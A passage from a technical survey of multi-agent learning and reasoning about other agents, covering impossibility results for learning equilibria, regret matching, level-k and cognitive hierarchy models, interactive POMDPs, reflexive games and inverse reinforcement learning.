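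The argument is easiest to follow when players care only about the current round. The snack version of the game, in which A tries to match B and each prize is a different snack, has the same structure.

1. Suppose that both players forecast well. Since no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, at least one of them must be randomising. A player who randomises must be unsure what the other will do, and if that forecast is accurate, the other is randomising too.
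2. A rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose that after ten rounds, B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. Ignoring what the snacks cost, B is indifferent only if 0.127 times the value of a coke equals 0.873 times the value of a bag of chips. B would have to like coke about 6.87 times as much as chips, and even a tiny departure from the exact ratio would give B a strict preference.
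3. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records of the first ten rounds. B's forecast depends on the record and on B's initial beliefs, but not on B's own tastes, because A does not know those tastes and cannot act on them. So at most 1,048,576 ratios could make B indifferent in round eleven. B's actual ratio comes from a continuous distribution, which gives any finite list of values a total probability of zero. The same is true of a countably infinite list, so it makes no difference how many rounds they play.
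4. With probability one, then, neither player is ever exactly indifferent, and both make a definite move in every round. By step 1, they cannot both be forecasting well. In every round, at least one of them gives a substantial probability to a move that the other is certain not to make.

Jordan had used a similar argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn a randomised equilibrium. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. This was harder because patient players might follow elaborate policies that involve no randomising and that the other player could sometimes predict. They might also accept a loss now to influence what happens later, so a player who is indifferent between two actions no longer necessarily expects the same immediate payoff from each.

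Their proof starts by assuming that both players do learn to predict. At some point, then, both are likely to forecast the next m rounds accurately. Either player can get close to zero on average by tossing a coin. Since their payoffs nearly cancel out and their forecasts are accurate, neither can expect much more than zero. But if A were almost certain to show heads in the next round, B would predict it and could win about 1 in that round, then toss a coin from then on. B could then expect much more than zero, so A must be randomising. By the same reasoning, both players must randomise in each of the m rounds.

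A player who randomises throughout must be indifferent between showing heads m times and showing tails m times, followed in each case by its best policy. If its reward for heads were slightly higher, showing heads would be better, provided m is large enough that what happens after the m rounds cannot reverse the comparison. So once the rest of the player's payoffs are fixed, at most one value of the reward for heads leaves it indifferent. Since the reward is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing that value is again zero, so the assumption that both players learn to predict must be false.

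Foster and Young show that when λ is small enough, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They also show that if normally distributed random amounts are added to the payoffs of any finite game, prediction fails with positive probability. An outside observer may still see regularities. For example, if both players in matching pennies best respond to the frequencies of each other's past actions, those frequencies converge to the equilibrium ones, even though neither player is randomising.

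### What the result depends on

Whether players learn to predict each other depends partly on what counts as a good prediction. Foster and Young compare A's forecast with what B is going to do given B's actual tastes. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that in games with incomplete information, one should look for an equilibrium in the players' beliefs and not in their true policies. If half of the types that B might be would show heads, 50% is a reasonable forecast even though B has already decided. According to *Belief Learning*, A keeps learning about B's tastes in such an equilibrium, but never learns enough to be sure of B's next move. Foster and Young accept that beliefs of this kind can be correct on average over all the types that fit the record, but argue that the forecasts are still not close to correct for almost any particular opponent.

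It also matters that nature draws the payoffs only once. Suppose instead that before every round, each player receives a new private bonus for showing heads, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If both players forecast that the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, each will show heads exactly when its own bonus is positive. This happens half the time, so both forecasts give the right odds, and they stay right because past rounds contain no information about the next bonus. Each player always has a definite preference, but its choices look random to the other. Harsanyi interpreted randomised equilibria this way in 1973.

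If the bonus never changed, the same rule would make B show the same side in every round. A would notice and respond, B would come to expect the response and switch, and the 50% forecasts would no longer fit the record. Prediction fails by Foster and Young's strict standard whether the payoffs are fixed or change every round, since A never knows which move B has settled on. But when the payoffs change every round, A is missing only the equivalent of a coin toss. Fixed payoffs give A a lasting fact about B to learn, and A's responses to what it has learned change how B behaves. Because the draw is fixed, this is a failure of learning and not just a lack of information about the current round.

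Young writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that two other assumptions are essential to the result. The first is that the unknown payoffs could lie anywhere in some interval. If the players know that the payoffs come from a finite or countable list, they can tailor their forecasts to it, and the result can fail. The second is that the players optimise exactly. A player who only nearly optimises can play the better move more often, with a probability that varies smoothly with its advantage. Such a player randomises without being exactly indifferent, and a co-player can learn the probabilities.

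Young considers the uncertainty about payoffs more important than the assumption of perfect rationality, because the uncertainty is realistic, whereas there is little or no evidence that people optimise exactly. But the theorem rules out a general method of prediction only for perfectly rational players. It leaves open whether players who are slightly less than perfectly rational could learn to predict each other approximately.

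Young and Foster described one way to do this in 2003. Each player picks a random hypothesis about the probabilities with which the other chooses its actions, and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. From time to time, the player compares the hypothesis with the other's moves over a long sample of rounds. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new hypothesis at random. With a large enough sample and a small enough tolerance, the players are near an equilibrium almost all of the time. They reach it by trying hypotheses until they find a set that fits, without needing to work out what the others want.

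### Learning without modelling goals

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players can achieve if they ignore each other's goals altogether. They call a learning rule *uncoupled* if the way a player adjusts its policy does not depend on the other players' payoffs. It may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing. In symbols, player i's policy xᵢ changes at a rate

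dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x, uᵢ),

where x stands for everyone's current policies and uᵢ for player i's own payoff function. Most familiar learning rules are uncoupled, including best responding to the others' past frequencies. Hart and Mas-Colell did not require the rule to be rational in any sense. They proved that no rule of this form leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

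One of their proofs uses a game of Jordan's with three players in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability one half. Suppose players 2 and 3 do this, but player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.52. If one of player 3's payoffs were about 1.08 instead of 1, these probabilities would be the only equilibrium, because player 1's equilibrium probability is the one that makes player 3 indifferent between its two actions. A rule that always leads to equilibrium would have to keep player 1 at 0.52 in the altered game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must keep it at 0.52 in the original game too.

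So when the other two players are at equilibrium, no player tends to correct its own small deviations. A matrix can describe how each player's rate of change responds to a small deviation by each player. Deviations reliably shrink only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, which makes their sum negative. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which measure how each player corrects its own deviations. Here these entries are all zero, so the equilibrium cannot be stable in the required way.

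This result covers deterministic rules that depend only on the current state. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied players who can also experiment at random and remember past rounds. Random experiments are not enough if players remember only the last round. A player whose last action was a best response then has to repeat it, because the others' payoffs, which it does not know, could make the current combination of actions the only equilibrium. In some games this prevents the players from ever reaching the actual equilibrium.

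Remembering the last two rounds is enough for players to reach an equilibrium in any game that has one in which nobody randomises. Each player repeats their move if nobody changed moves between those two rounds and their own move is a best response to the others' moves. Otherwise, they pick a move at random. Once the players have repeated an equilibrium, they all stay there. If they repeat anything else, at least one player is not best responding and so picks at random, which leaves a chance of moving away. Eventually, they will play an equilibrium twice in a row by chance.

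But this can take a very long time. With ten players who have two actions each, there are 1,024 combinations of moves. If only one of them is an equilibrium, random play takes about a million rounds on average to produce it twice in a row. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

When every equilibrium involves randomising, the players need more memory. With a long enough record of past moves, Hart and Mas-Colell's players can make the long-run frequencies of play match an approximate equilibrium. For the probabilities they use in each round to converge as well, remembering only the last R rounds is not enough, however large R is. But if the players can also store a finite amount of information of their own choosing, they can recognise when a search has succeeded and keep the result. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that exhaustive experimentation is key to convergence. Even requiring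 players never to play the action that is currently worst would rule out convergence in some games.

Foster and Young's regret testing (2006) works with even less information. A player picks its action probabilities at random and uses them for a long block of rounds. It then calculates its *regret* for each action, which is how much more it would have earned by taking that action throughout the block if the others had made the same moves. If any regret exceeds a small threshold, the player picks new probabilities at random. Otherwise it keeps the old ones. Young reports that in any two-player game, with suitable settings, the players are close to equilibrium nearly all the time. A player does not have to predict its opponent or, according to the original article's title, even know that it has one.

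### What regret can reach, and how fast

Regret can also guide play directly, without a random search. In the *regret matching* rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, a player calculates its regret for each action over all past rounds. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to the regrets, or chooses at random if there are none. Young explains that whatever the others do, a player who follows this rule ends up with no positive average regret. If everyone follows it, the joint frequencies of their actions settle into a set that includes all the Nash equilibria but is generally larger.

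*Correlated equilibrium*, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974, helps to describe this set. Suppose two cars approach a junction. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green does best to go, since the other will wait, and a driver who sees red does best to wait. Each driver's expected payoff is 0.5. Without the light, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is for each to go with probability 1/11, which gives both an expected payoff of 0. A correlated equilibrium is any probability distribution over combinations of actions in which, as here, nobody gains by departing from the action recommended to them.

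Regret matching of the kind Young describes leads to *coarse* correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to a single action before seeing its recommendation, though it might gain by departing from some recommendations after seeing them. Related rules that calculate a separate regret for each pair of actions lead to ordinary correlated equilibria. The players need no outside signal, such as a traffic light, because responding to the same history is enough to correlate their actions. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players reach it.

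Players can learn much faster if they do not have to reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each player has two actions. Under regret matching, the expected square of a player's total positive regret grows by at most 4 per round, so the player's average regret after T rounds is at most about 2/√T. After 40,000 rounds this bound is 0.01, whether there are two players or twenty. The random search for a Nash equilibrium could take a trillion rounds with twenty players. Hart and Mas-Colell say only that convergence appears to be faster for correlated equilibria, and other methods of finding Nash equilibria may be quicker than theirs. But a search that depends on all the players happening to choose the right combination at once takes exponentially longer as the number of players grows.

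A player can have low regret and still earn less than it could have. The regret calculation holds the other players' past moves fixed, so a player who always defects against tit for tat has no regret, even though steady cooperation would have earned more. Joint play also converges to a set, and the players may keep moving around within it.

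## Reasoning about other agents to a finite depth, 1995 to 2014

Nachbar's players run into trouble because each tries to model a co-player as capable as itself. From the mid-1990s, experimental economists and AI researchers studied agents that avoid this problem by reasoning only a few steps. Such an agent guesses how an unthinking player behaves and works out the best response. It may then work out the best response to that response, but it eventually stops. Every step is an ordinary calculation, so there is no regress, but the agent has to assume that everyone else stops sooner than it does.

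### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard test is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone realises this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero.

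In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If we ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one of these assumptions. Their level-k player thinks that the others are spread over all the levels below k. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

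f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but ignores everyone at level k or above. If τ is 1.5, for example, there are 1.5 times as many players at level 1 as at level 0, so a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

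| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) each, and saw all the guesses after every round. Four groups, totaling 67 people, aimed for two thirds of the average. Three groups aimed for half the average, and three for four thirds of it.

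In the first round, the groups aiming for two thirds guessed 37 on average, and nobody guessed zero. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between the two, and at most 10% were at level 3 or deeper. Given what the others guessed, the best guess would have been about 25, close to the level-2 number. The groups aiming for four thirds suggest that people start reasoning from 50. Elimination from 100 rules out no guesses in that version, but the median guess was 66, almost exactly four thirds of 50.

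Guesses fell in later rounds, with medians of 33, 29, 14 and 10 in one group, but players do not seem to have been reasoning more deeply. Nagel compared each guess with the previous round's average and found that two steps below that average was still the most common choice in round four. A simpler rule explained the changes better. Players whose guess had been too high relative to the previous average usually aimed lower the next time, relative to the new average, and players who had been too low aimed higher. About 73% of the changes fit this rule, so most of the movement towards equilibrium seems to have come from experience.

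Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data. The mean estimate was 1.61 and the median 1.30, but the estimate varied a lot between groups. It was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for readers who entered newspaper contests and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, and half fell between 0.98 and 2.21.

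The same model explains why people sometimes come close to equilibrium on their first attempt. Suppose that many firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for 30% of them. A firm that enters earns 1 if there is room for all entrants and 0 if there isn't, and a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Level-0 firms enter half the time. Level-1 firms expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. With τ at 1.5, level-2 firms expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Firms at every higher level expect more than 30% to enter, so they stay out. In total about 36% enter, which is close to 30% even though no firm has calculated an equilibrium.

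### Planning with models of the co-player

These games last one round, and every player knows the others' goals. Interactive POMDPs drop both restrictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. An ordinary POMDP can represent another agent only as noise in the transition probabilities.

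*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) includes a model of the other agent in the state. For an agent i with one co-player j, an interactive state is a pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of j. Some models are simple, such as "j picks each action with equal probability". In others, j is a rational planner with beliefs and a *frame*, which includes its possible actions, senses and reward function. A belief and a frame together make up a type in Harsanyi's sense. If i doesn't know what j wants, it spreads its probability over models with different reward functions.

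The recursive modelling method, which Gmytrasiewicz had developed with Edmund Durfee, already placed models of agents inside one another. Interactive POMDPs built on it by adding belief updating and planning over a sequence of steps.

After each round, i updates its beliefs in four steps:

1. For each model of j that it considers possible, i solves j's planning problem to find out what j would have done.
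2. From these actions and its own, i works out how likely each new physical state is.
3. For each observation that j might have made in the new state, i updates j's beliefs in the way that j would. The frame, including j's goal, stays the same.
4. i weights every combination of new state and new model by the probability of what i itself observed, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

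In symbols, i's new probability for the pair (s′, m′) is

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) P(aⱼ | m) T(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) K(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′),

where the sum runs over the old states and models, j's possible actions aⱼ and j's possible observations oⱼ. Here a stands for both agents' actions, T for the probability of moving from s to s′, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ for the probabilities of what each agent observes. K is 1 if a co-player with model m would have model m′ after doing aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. β does the rescaling.

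In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent can open a door, for a reward of 10 if it finds the prize or −100 if it finds the tiger. It can also listen for a growl, for a reward of −1, and it places the growl on the correct side 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A listening agent may hear the creak of a door the other opens.

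Suppose that i doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that j doesn't either. i listens, hears a growl on the left and hears no creak. Someone with no idea where the tiger is does best to listen, so i concludes that j listened too. j must then have heard a growl on one side or the other and now gives the left door a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15. Before taking its own observation into account, i puts the chance that the tiger is on the left and j heard it there at 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. After weighting by its own growl, i has these probabilities:

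| | j thinks the tiger is probably on the left | j thinks it is probably on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Agent i is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that j thinks so too. Agent j's beliefs matter because the growls i has heard become useless as soon as j opens a door. In a longer version, i starts with no information about j's beliefs, but with two steps left it can predict with about 97% probability that j will listen. An agent that treats j as fixed noise has to keep that estimate at 80%.

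In this example i knows j's goal, but the same update works when i doesn't. Suppose i is certain that j knows the tiger is on the left, and i thinks j is equally likely to want the prize or the tiger. A creak from the right-hand door has a probability of 0.9 if j opened that door and 0.05 if j opened the other. If i hears that creak, the probability it gives to j wanting the prize rises from 50% to about 95%. If i were unsure of j's beliefs, the creak would be weaker evidence of j's goal, because j would also open the right-hand door if it wanted the tiger and wrongly thought the tiger was there.

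An agent's model of another agent can contain a model of the first, so the beliefs could be nested without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build them up from level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 models of its co-player. At level 2, it considers models up to level 1, and so on. To choose an action, a level-2 agent first solves the level-0 models, uses the results to solve the level-1 models, and then solves its own problem.

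If an agent considers at most M models at each level, an agent at level l must solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, a level-3 agent must solve about a thousand, and each can be very hard on its own. In the tiger game, an agent has three actions and six possible observations, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans for two steps and about 3 × 10²⁰ for three. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the number of combinations of states and beliefs, the growth in possible plans as the horizon lengthens, and the nesting, which makes the other two worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the number of combinations by tracking a random sample of states and models at each level, but does not reduce the number of possible plans.

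### Reflexive games

A separate line of work began in the Soviet Union, where the psychologist and mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre introduced the term "reflexive games" in 1965. He discussed these games qualitatively and did not offer a general solution. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, survey the mathematical theory that followed, much of it their own work at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow.

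An agent may need two kinds of reflexion. *Informational reflexion* concerns the unknown facts of the game, such as the other agents' goals, and what the others believe about those facts. *Strategic reflexion* concerns the rules the others use to make decisions. Level-k models deal only with strategic reflexion, since players know the payoffs but not how far the others reason. Interactive POMDPs can represent both kinds.

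Novikov and Chkhartishvili represent informational reflexion with an *awareness structure*. If θ is the unknown fact, then θ₁ is agent 1's belief about it, θ₁₂ is agent 1's belief about agent 2's belief, and so on. Each belief is a single value. They call the agent 2 that agent 1 imagines a *phantom agent*, and it may differ from the real one. The Ben whom Ann imagined doubting her is an example.

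An *informational equilibrium* assigns an action to every agent, whether real or a phantom that exists only in another agent's beliefs. Each agent chooses the action it believes is best against the agents it imagines, and agents with the same beliefs act alike. The belief structure must contain only finitely many different agents. The equilibrium is stable if every agent, including the phantoms, observes exactly what it expected.

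Novikov (2005), in *Game-Theoretical Models of Team Building*, describes a two-agent case in which a stable equilibrium depends on false beliefs. The agents share a job and want to keep its total cost low. An agent with efficiency r incurs a cost of y²/2r for doing a share y of the job, so the total cost is lowest when each agent's share is proportional to its efficiency. Each agent knows its own efficiency, guesses the other's, and assumes that the other shares these beliefs. They can observe each other's shares but not costs.

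Agent 1's true efficiency is 1.5 and agent 2's is 2.5, so agent 1 should do 37.5% of the work. But agent 1 thinks agent 2's efficiency is 1.8, and agent 2 thinks agent 1's is 2.2. Agent 1 therefore does 1.5/(1.5 + 1.8) = 45.5% and expects agent 2 to do the other 54.5%. Agent 2 actually does 2.5/(2.5 + 2.2) = 53.2% and expects 46.8% from agent 1. Each sees the other do slightly less than expected and lowers its guess. The guesses settle at about 1.747 for agent 2 and 2.147 for agent 1, still far from the true values of 2.5 and 1.5. Agent 1 now does 46.2% and agent 2 does 53.8%, which is what each expects of the other, so neither has reason to change its guess.

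The beliefs survive because each agent's behaviour confirms the other's mistake. Agent 2 overrates agent 1 and does too little. Agent 1 takes this as a sign that agent 2 is inefficient and does too much, which is what agent 2 expected. Let r₁₂ be agent 1's guess about agent 2, r₂₁ be agent 2's guess about agent 1, and r₁ and r₂ be the true values. Any pair of guesses with r₁₂ × r₂₁ = r₁ × r₂ is stable, so there are infinitely many false equilibria. Here the mistake raises the total cost by only about 3%. If the agents could also see each other's costs, they could calculate the true efficiencies immediately.

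Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, relates awareness structures to Harsanyi's types. A structure with finitely many agents corresponds to a finite set of types without a common prior, where each type is certain of one state of affairs. This makes the games much easier to solve than games on the universal type space, but it means that agents can hold false beliefs and cannot be uncertain. Later versions let an agent consider a set of possible worlds.

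The Moscow researchers model strategic reflexion by sorting agents into ranks, much like levels. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) shows that the various models differ only in how the population divides into ranks, what each rank believes about that division, how an agent responds to the actions it expects, and what rank 0 does. The behaviour assumed for rank 0 can matter a great deal because every higher rank builds on it. The paper cites work in which replacing random choice at rank 0 with more realistic behaviour greatly improved predictions of what people do.

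### When the co-player is an equal

An agent in any of these hierarchies assumes the others reason at a lower level than it does, so two agents at the same level are wrong about each other, however high that level is. If everyone in the guessing game is at level 2 of the level-k model, each guesses 22.2 because they expect an average of 33.3. The average is then 22.2, and anyone who had guessed 14.8 would have won.

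Learning may not help either, because a level-2 agent in an interactive POMDP considers only models of its co-player up to level 1. If the co-player is also at level 2, the agent's prior has no grain of truth. A shallower model may happen to predict the same moves, but this isn't guaranteed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents can fail against a more sophisticated opponent. They attribute this to self-reference, since a fully optimal agent would need to model the other agent's model of itself.

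Camerer and colleagues considered letting agents recognise that others may reason as many steps as they do. They pointed out that the players at each level would then need beliefs consistent with their own behaviour, which means solving for an equilibrium within every level. This version also fit worse than the original model in the five data sets they tried. However, the original model failed badly in three games where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to, and they thought that some awareness of equals might explain those choices.

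Ignoring one's equals matters more when there are more of them. In the cognitive hierarchy, players overlook everyone at their own level or above. With τ at 1.5, that is 44% of the population for a level-2 player, 19% for a level-3 player, and 2% for a level-5 player. Deep thinkers therefore have nearly correct beliefs when few others think as deeply. This does not hold when two copies of the same program play each other, because each one's opponent is its equal.

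The main defence of these models is that people and machines do reason to a limited depth. Later work on people mostly supports this. Novikov concludes from the experimental literature that people rarely reason beyond two levels. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, compared the cognitive hierarchy with models in which players make more mistakes when the mistakes lose them little. They found evidence of such mistakes and, in some games, evidence that players underestimate one another. For machines, the number of models they must solve also limits depth, but a little depth can still help. Novikov and colleagues describe simulations of vehicles trying to get past sensors to a target. Slightly more vehicles got through when some of them predicted the others' next moves. Researchers have since measured depth of reasoning in language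 models too.

A low measured level doesn't always mean that someone expects others to reason shallowly. With only two players, the lower guess always wins because it is closer to two thirds of the average. Zero is then the best guess whatever the other person does. Yet in Camerer and colleagues' data, two-player groups at a community college guessed 54 on average, and even students at Caltech guessed 22. They didn't need to predict anyone, so their mistake was about the game itself. Depth of reasoning also changes with circumstances. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimate of τ in one version of the game, and people sometimes reason further when an experimenter asks what they expect others to do. So someone's level in one game doesn't reliably predict their level in the next.

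It is also unclear when deeper reasoning is worthwhile. Novikov reports that in two-person games where agents apply the same pattern of reasoning at every level, going beyond rank two brings no benefit. But in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, the players' actions depend on beliefs hundreds of levels up. The two results hold under different conditions, and according to Novikov, nobody has yet found the exact boundary between them.

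Most of these measurements come from games in which the players knew the payoffs. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data from signalling games, in which players must also infer what another player privately knows. The estimate of τ in those games was below 1, perhaps because inferring private information uses some of the working memory that people need for further steps of reasoning.

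## Inferring another agent's goals from its actions, 2000 to 2025

In the tiger game, agent i could learn something about j's goal from the creak of a door because it knew how a co-player with each goal would act. From about 2000, AI researchers and psychologists studied this kind of inference in its own right, mostly starting with an observer who watches another agent but takes no part. Their methods can work well in that setting, but they rely on assumptions about how goals lead to actions, which become less reliable when the other agent knows it is being watched.

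### From actions to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that would make an agent's policy optimal in a Markov decision process. This set is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, which, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

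Real behaviour is rarely optimal, so later methods usually assume that better actions are only more likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this assumption to model how people read each other's goals. If an agent in state s has goal g, it takes action a with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g)),

where Q is the expected value of taking the action and then pursuing the goal, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

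Suppose Ben is walking to either the café or the library, and Ann thinks the two are equally likely. At a junction, he would turn left with probability 0.8 if he wanted the café and 0.3 if he wanted the library. With β at 1, this means that left is better by about 1.39 units of value for the café and worse by about 0.85 for the library. Ben turns left. Ann's probability for the café is now

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

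A second left turn with the same probabilities would raise it to 0.88. Ann can also predict the second turn by averaging over the two goals. She now gives left a probability of 0.66, up from 0.55 before the first turn.

Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people, who watched short animations of "aliens" moving through a maze with three marked goals. The animations paused at 99 different points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which goals occasionally change, and at 0.82 with a version in which they never do. A crude rule based only on the alien's last step did almost as well, at 0.96, but it failed where the earlier path mattered. When an alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, people inferred that it probably wasn't heading for the goal behind the gap, even while its latest steps fitted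 that goal equally well. In a second experiment, 16 people judged what an alien had been aiming for earlier in its path. Their judgments correlated at 0.95 with the changing-goal version, 0.91 with the crude rule and 0.57 with the fixed-goal version.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method from goals that were places to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way. To infer a social goal, the observer has to work out what each agent would do if it wanted the other to succeed or fail.

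### Goals and mistakes

Some ambiguity about an agent's goals is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. Other reward functions predict the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, so an observer can sometimes tell them apart by watching the agent in more environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a third kind of ambiguity, which can remain however many environments the observer sees.

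"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair with p(R) = π. But any reward can be paired with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. If Ben walks to the library, he may want to go there, or he may want to go to the café and be very bad at getting to it.

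One might hope to rule out the strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- Ben has no goal, and his planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- Ben gets a reward at each moment for doing exactly what he does, and his planner maximises immediate reward.
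- Ben gets a penalty for doing exactly what he does, and his planner minimises immediate reward.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If Ben is good at getting what he wants, his behaviour also fits someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it, and reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages that can express basic operations, such as a change of sign, briefly. They also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

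Ann can predict what Ben will do in familiar situations without knowing which explanation of his policy is right, because every explanation that fits it makes the same predictions. But the right explanation matters if she wants to help him. Without assumptions about the planner, anything she does on his behalf has at least half the worst possible regret under some possible goal. The right explanation can also matter if his situation changes, which in a reflexive setting may happen just because Ann acts on what she has inferred.

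### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. Later researchers have asked how few of these assumptions are enough to infer goals.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people always plan well might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines, unless the observer knows that people underestimate how long work takes. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans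 in the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks or that the person plans fairly well.

They tested this on twelve simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or over-confident, and half also acted with random noise. After inferring an agent's goal, the program planned for that goal, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum possible reward it earned under the true one:

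| How the program models the agent's planning | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy planning | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the goals, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it together with the goals, from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row roughly fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since a program that makes almost no assumptions about the planner learns very little about the goal.

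Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about learning biases, because their neural network was a poor planner. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But the exact algorithm assumed that agents make no random errors. When otherwise perfect agents did make them, it earned only 8.7%, while both learned planners earned about 91%. A wrong assumption about random errors can therefore reduce the reward far more than an inexact planner does.

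Many goals can fit the same actions, so another approach is to look for all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a limit on how far each agent falls short of the best policy and keeps every reward consistent with those limits. This avoids a detailed model of the agents' errors, but someone has to supply the limits. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which an error in the assumed model of behaviour does no harm.

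### Learning more by changing one's own policy

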